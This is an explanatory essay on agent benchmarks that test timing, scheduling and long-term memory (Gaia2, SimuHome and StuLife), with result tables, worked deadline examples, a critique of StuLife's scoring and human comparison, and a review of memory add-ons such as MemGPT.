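Other events can depend on what the agent does. For a conditional event, the simulation checks at intervals whether a condition is met and triggers the event only if it is. For example, a cancellation may occur only if the agent has booked a ride. A validation event can end the run early, for example if there is still no ride 30 seconds after the user asked for one.

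The agent learns about events through notifications, which the program adds to the text the agent reads before its next step. *ARE* has three notification levels. The lowest covers only messages from the user, the middle one adds events such as emails, chat messages and calendar changes, and the highest covers everything. Gaia2 uses the middle level, so the agent would be notified of a colleague's chat reply, whereas at the lowest level it would have to check the chat app unprompted.

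Notifications also matter when a reply arrives somewhere unexpected. In another scenario, the agent asks the user's mother for a streaming password by chat, and the user then wants it forwarded to the user's father. The password arrives by email while the agent is still searching the chat app, so the agent has to stop searching and use the email.

Waiting is a tool call. The agent can pause for a set time or until the next notification, and the simulation speeds up during the pause, so a scenario lasting hours can run in minutes. In the cab task, pausing with no time limit would be a mistake, because a message may never arrive. Noisy versions of scenarios add tool failures and irrelevant messages, so an agent that resumes at the first notification may find only junk mail and have to wait out the rest of the three minutes.

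Even a sensible plan can miss the deadline. Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds to write each call, and the three minutes start when it sends its last message:

1. The last message goes out at 9:02:00, so the cab order is due at 9:05:00.
2. The agent asks to wait for 180 seconds. Writing that call takes until 9:02:20, so the pause ends at 9:05:20.
3. The agent sees that nobody has replied and orders the cab. The order goes through at 9:05:40.

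Gaia2's checker accepts an action up to 25 seconds late, so this order fails by 15 seconds. The agent should have waited about 140 seconds to allow for its thinking time, and looked up the address before the pause instead of after it. The 20-second figure is invented but realistic, since GPT-5 took about 23 seconds per call in CAR-bench.

### Gaia2's results by group

Gaia2 has five groups of original scenarios and two groups of variants. Most scenarios also require skills from other groups. For example, an agent must find the colleagues before it can order the cab on time. Froger and colleagues tried deliberately combining three or more abilities, but this made the tasks unnatural and the scores hard to interpret.

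The table gives average success over three runs of each scenario. The overall score is the average of the seven groups.

| Group | What it tests | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding and combining information | 79.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| Execution | Making many changes in the right order | 69.2% | 57.9% | 39.2% | 34.2% |
| Ambiguity | Noticing unclear or impossible requests | 51.9% | 24.2% | 18.1% | 8.3% |
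| Adaptability | Responding to events during the task | 40.4% | 38.1% | 17.5% | 24.0% |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | 0.0% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Noise | Working despite faults and distractions | 35.4% | 27.7% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | 17.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Overall | | 42.1% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 20.1% |

GPT-5 had the best overall score but didn't pass a single timed run. The main reason seems to be slowness, because the more it thought, the better it did on ordinary changes and the worse on timed ones:

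| GPT-5's thinking level | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues checked this by rerunning the timed scenarios without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5's success rate at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5's overall score would have been about 47% if its score on the timed scenarios had been 34.4% instead of 0%.

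Some of the remaining failures are due to the program running the agents, which allowed only one call at a time even though some scenarios require several actions within a narrow window. Still, GPT-5 got half as many timed scenarios right as ordinary execution ones even when its thinking time wasn't counted. It is worth testing any agent on timed tasks both with and without its thinking time counted, as Froger and colleagues did. An agent that passes only when thinking time isn't counted needs to run faster or start sooner, but more speed won't be enough for one that fails both ways.

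The two groups of variants alter 160 original scenarios. If those 160 are typical, noise lowered GPT-5's score by about 13 percentage points from its average on the five original groups, but lowered Kimi K2's by only about 2. In the Agent2Agent variants, other agents take over some of the phone's apps, and the main agent has to send them requests instead of using the tools directly. GPT-5's score fell by about 30 points in these variants, while the score of the much weaker Llama 4 Maverick rose by about 2.

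In a smaller test of these variants, using a stronger model for either the main agent or the apps raised the score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.3% when used for all the agents, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 8.5%. Using one model for the main agent and the other for the apps gave scores of 16% to 18%.

These models date from 2025, and their successors may be faster and more accurate, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do on time. The trade-off between thinking longer and acting promptly would still apply to any model.

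### Scheduling an action in advance

Agents can often schedule an action in advance, so they don't always have to be running when it is due. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang et al., 2025) tests this in a simulated house with 17 types of device. The clock moves in steps of a tenth of a second, and the simulator recalculates the temperature, humidity, light and air quality at each step. The clock normally runs in real time, but testers can speed it up to check whether the lights went off at midnight without waiting until then.

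In one kind of task, the agent has to make the dishwasher finish at the same time as the washing machine. If the washing machine has 50 minutes left and the dishwasher needs 35, the agent should schedule the dishwasher to start in 15 minutes. The agent gets the remaining times from the devices, subtracts, and gives the scheduler an absolute start time and a list of commands.

The scheduler confirms that it has stored the commands, but it doesn't check whether they will work. Suppose the agent schedules an air conditioner to go to 22 degrees at 18:00. If the air conditioner is off at that time, the command fails, and the agent never gets an error message. The agent should have scheduled the air conditioner to turn on first. Seo and colleagues designed the scheduler this way because a real device may change after a command is scheduled, so the outcome isn't certain in advance.

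This removes the main way agents recover from mistakes. In the ToolSandbox task with low-battery mode, the agent could learn each missing step from an error and try again. Here it has to anticipate the missing step, as it would when setting up an automatic booking for the moment next month's rooms become available.

The test has 600 tasks, half of them impossible. Some requests contain contradictory times, such as a deadline before a device can finish its cycle. Most of the 18 agents tested handled direct commands reliably, but scheduling was the hardest category. Changing the agent program or training a model on successful runs didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 did substantially better at scheduling but took three to five times as long, which Seo and colleagues consider impractical for a smart home. The delay matters for a command like "turn on the light", but a user scheduling something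 for tonight can probably wait another minute for a correct answer.

### A term in which mistakes carry forward

StuLife covers a whole university term, and nearly half of its 1,284 tasks require the agent to act without a direct request. For instance, the agent might be told only that it is 16:00 on Sunday of Week 0. It should then check its calendar, see that it has a class and walk there. In one transcript, an agent given this message started listing the chapters of the student handbook instead.

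The missed class often begins with an earlier mistake. The first task includes a message announcing two introductory courses. One meets twice a day throughout Week 0, and the other meets once a day in Week 0 and twice a day in Week 19. The calendar tool can't repeat events, so the agent has to add all 35 sessions one by one. In another transcript, the agent added two sessions, both on the first Monday, and finished the task, so an agent that later checked this calendar would find nothing for the other 33.

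Saving too little detail has the same effect. On a Wednesday, one agent was told to walk a route through five places the next morning. It put "Campus Challenge" in the calendar without listing the places. On Thursday it did check the calendar but found only the title and went to the campus center to look for more information. A person doing the same task wrote the five places in the event's description.

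StuLife links its club tasks more strictly. The student has to join five clubs by emailing applications, and if one application fails, every later task for that club fails automatically. If the 140 club tasks are spread evenly across the clubs, one wrong application could cause 27 further failures. StuLife accepts only emails that match the expected text word for word, so one altered sentence would make an application fail.

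Links like this make a low score harder to interpret, because 28 failed tasks may come from one mistake. A tester could run the term again, restoring the correct world state before each task. The difference between the two scores would show how much earlier mistakes lowered the first score.

### StuLife's score and results

Exams count for 50 of the 100 points in StuLife's overall score, attendance for 30 and campus life for 20. Cai and colleagues tested 14 model configurations and had several university students do the tasks for comparison. The table shows the students' results beside those of the two highest-scoring models.

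| Measure | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 100 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 85.2 |
| Class tasks | 7.8% | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| Daily campus tasks | 14.2% | 21.8% | 91.1% |
| Exam questions | 16.9% | 18.8% | 82.5% |
| Tasks that depend on earlier information | 6.5% | 10.7% | 84.9% |
| Self-started tasks | 4.7% | 4.5% | 88.1% |

(The models' success rates fit a total of 939 scored tasks, not 1,284, so Cai and colleagues may have left some tasks out of the scoring.)

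All the models scored below 19% on the exams, even though each question has four options and guessing should get about 25% right. Poor attendance probably explains the low scores. Half of the 160 questions are in the midterm, which the student has to take in the right classroom at the right time. The other half are in the final exam, which is online.

Cai and colleagues don't report results for the two exams separately, but GPT-5 answered 27 questions correctly in total. If it missed every midterm, all 27 were among the 80 questions in the final, or 34%. Someone guessing would get 20 right on average, and 27 or more about one time in twenty. GPT-5 may therefore have known little of the course material.

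This also affects the overall score. An agent that skipped everything except the final exam and guessed its answers would average about 6 points. According to the scoring rules, it would also keep the 6 points for personal responsibility, since it would have no bookings or meetings to miss. Its total would be about 12 points, or two-thirds of GPT-5's score.

The scoring program may apply the responsibility rule differently. Llama 3.1 8B completed no daily campus tasks, and nearly all of its 5.8 points came from exams. It would help to run an agent that only guesses and publish its score beside the others.

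### How much of the gap comes from the set-up

Cai and colleagues conclude that models "completely lack the intrinsic drive and autonomy that define human agency." The agents and the people took different tests, so the results don't support such a strong conclusion.

The agents kept nothing between tasks except what they had saved with tools, while the people remembered the whole term. When told that it was 16:00 on Sunday, the people could recall that they had a class, but the agent first had to suspect that it had forgotten something. People could also learn from earlier tasks that an announcement giving only the time usually means that something is due, which an agent without memory cannot do.

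The general instructions make this worse because they don't warn the agent that it will forget everything after each task. A person who knew this would take much more careful notes. Without the warning, an agent in a lecture has little reason to copy a rule into the calendar, which isn't an obvious place for lecture notes anyway.

The rules taught in class are arbitrary so that an agent has to save them for the exam and can't answer from general knowledge. One programming lecture introduces an "Elemental Naming Shift Protocol", which adds 1 to the position of an item in a list if its name begins with a vowel.

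Cai and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their long-term memory measure tests whether an agent saves information and looks it up later. When they supplied the necessary information with the questions, GPT-5 got 98.5% of the class questions and 97.5% of the exam questions right. People taking the ordinary test got 88.6% and 82.5%. So the questions were easy for GPT-5, and almost all of its failures came from not having the information or not being in the classroom.

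Passing a self-started task also requires several steps, which helps explain the 4.7% success rate. For a class task, an agent must have saved the session correctly, then check the calendar when the time comes, walk to the right room and answer the question. If an agent had a 47% chance of completing each step, independent of the others, it would pass only about 5% of the tasks, so a score this low doesn't necessarily mean a complete lack of initiative.

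The set-up only partly explains GPT-5's failures. A working assistant may also start each conversation without remembering the last one, and the user will still expect it to keep appointments. It therefore needs to check the calendar without being asked, and GPT-5 usually wasn't where it should have been. The score is reasonable evidence about agents used this way, but weak evidence about models in general.

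A fairer comparison would have a different student do each task, with only the shared calendar and the same instructions, so that no one could rely on memory of earlier tasks. If those students also missed most of their classes, the gap between people and agents would mostly reflect the set-up.

The whole term is far too long for GPT-5 to read at once. Its tasks average about 5,800 tokens each and total roughly 7.4 million, so agents that work for months need some way to choose what information to keep.

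### Giving the agent a memory

Cai and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, a thinking version of Qwen3 235B. The table shows the main ones.

| Help given to the agent | Overall score | Exam questions | Self-started tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 16.9% | 1.8% |
| Advice on planning and keeping a calendar | 16.9 | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Advice on how to do each kind of task | 17.3 | 17.5% | 0.9% |
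| Plain retrieval | 11.0 | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| MemGPT | 20.0 | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| MemGPT with both kinds of advice | 21.1 | 25.6% | 3.8% |

Plain retrieval searches the transcripts of earlier tasks for text that resembles the current one and adds the closest matches to the model's input. It made the agent worse at nearly everything. Cai and colleagues blame the irrelevant material retrieved along with the useful part. Self-started tasks pose another difficulty, because an announcement that it is 8:00 resembles every other announcement of the time and has little in common with the message that set up the class.

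MemGPT organises stored information instead of returning raw transcripts. It improved the exam results considerably but left self-started tasks at 1.4%, because remembering the timetable doesn't help an agent that never checks what is due. The planning advice raised success on class tasks from 2.1% to 5.1% but did not improve the exam results.

The combined version did best overall. Its instructions are to check the calendar at every decision point and to add a separate entry for each session of a course, which should prevent the mistake with the 35 sessions. The agent still completed only 3.8% of self-started tasks, so the instructions weren't enough for this model.

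Some of the improvement may not carry over to other settings. The instructions include advice specific to StuLife, such as booking a seat in the library that holds the book, and their example of a recurring commitment, "every day in Week 0", uses the wording of the first task. The runs were also not repeated, and in a term of linked tasks one good or bad early decision could move the score by several points.

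A follow-up, *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, April 2026), treats looking something up as a skill to learn. It gives an agent a store of facts, past episodes and lessons from earlier successes and failures, plus an action that searches it. When the agent searches during training, the program goes back to that point and reruns the task from there without the search. The agent gets a reward if the run with the search was better or shorter, and a penalty if it was worse. Comparing the two runs shows which searches were useful, which a single result at the end of a run can't do.

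The method raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, from 6.3 to 19.3. The share of tasks it completed rose from 2.6% to 12.4%, the same as GPT-5's in the original test. Simpler methods helped less. Having the model write reflections on its past attempts raised the score to 11.3, and combining this with training raised it to 13.5.

Unlike GPT-5, the small model had a memory, and it learned from rewards on the same tasks that made up its score, because StuLife has no separate training tasks. A real assistant rarely finds out whether each errand succeeded, and it can't go back to the start of an errand and try it again, this time without looking something up. Still, the result shows that much of the original gap could be closed without a larger model. Running GPT-5 or a newer model with the same store of experience, but without rewards from the test tasks, would show how much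 of the improvement came from memory alone.
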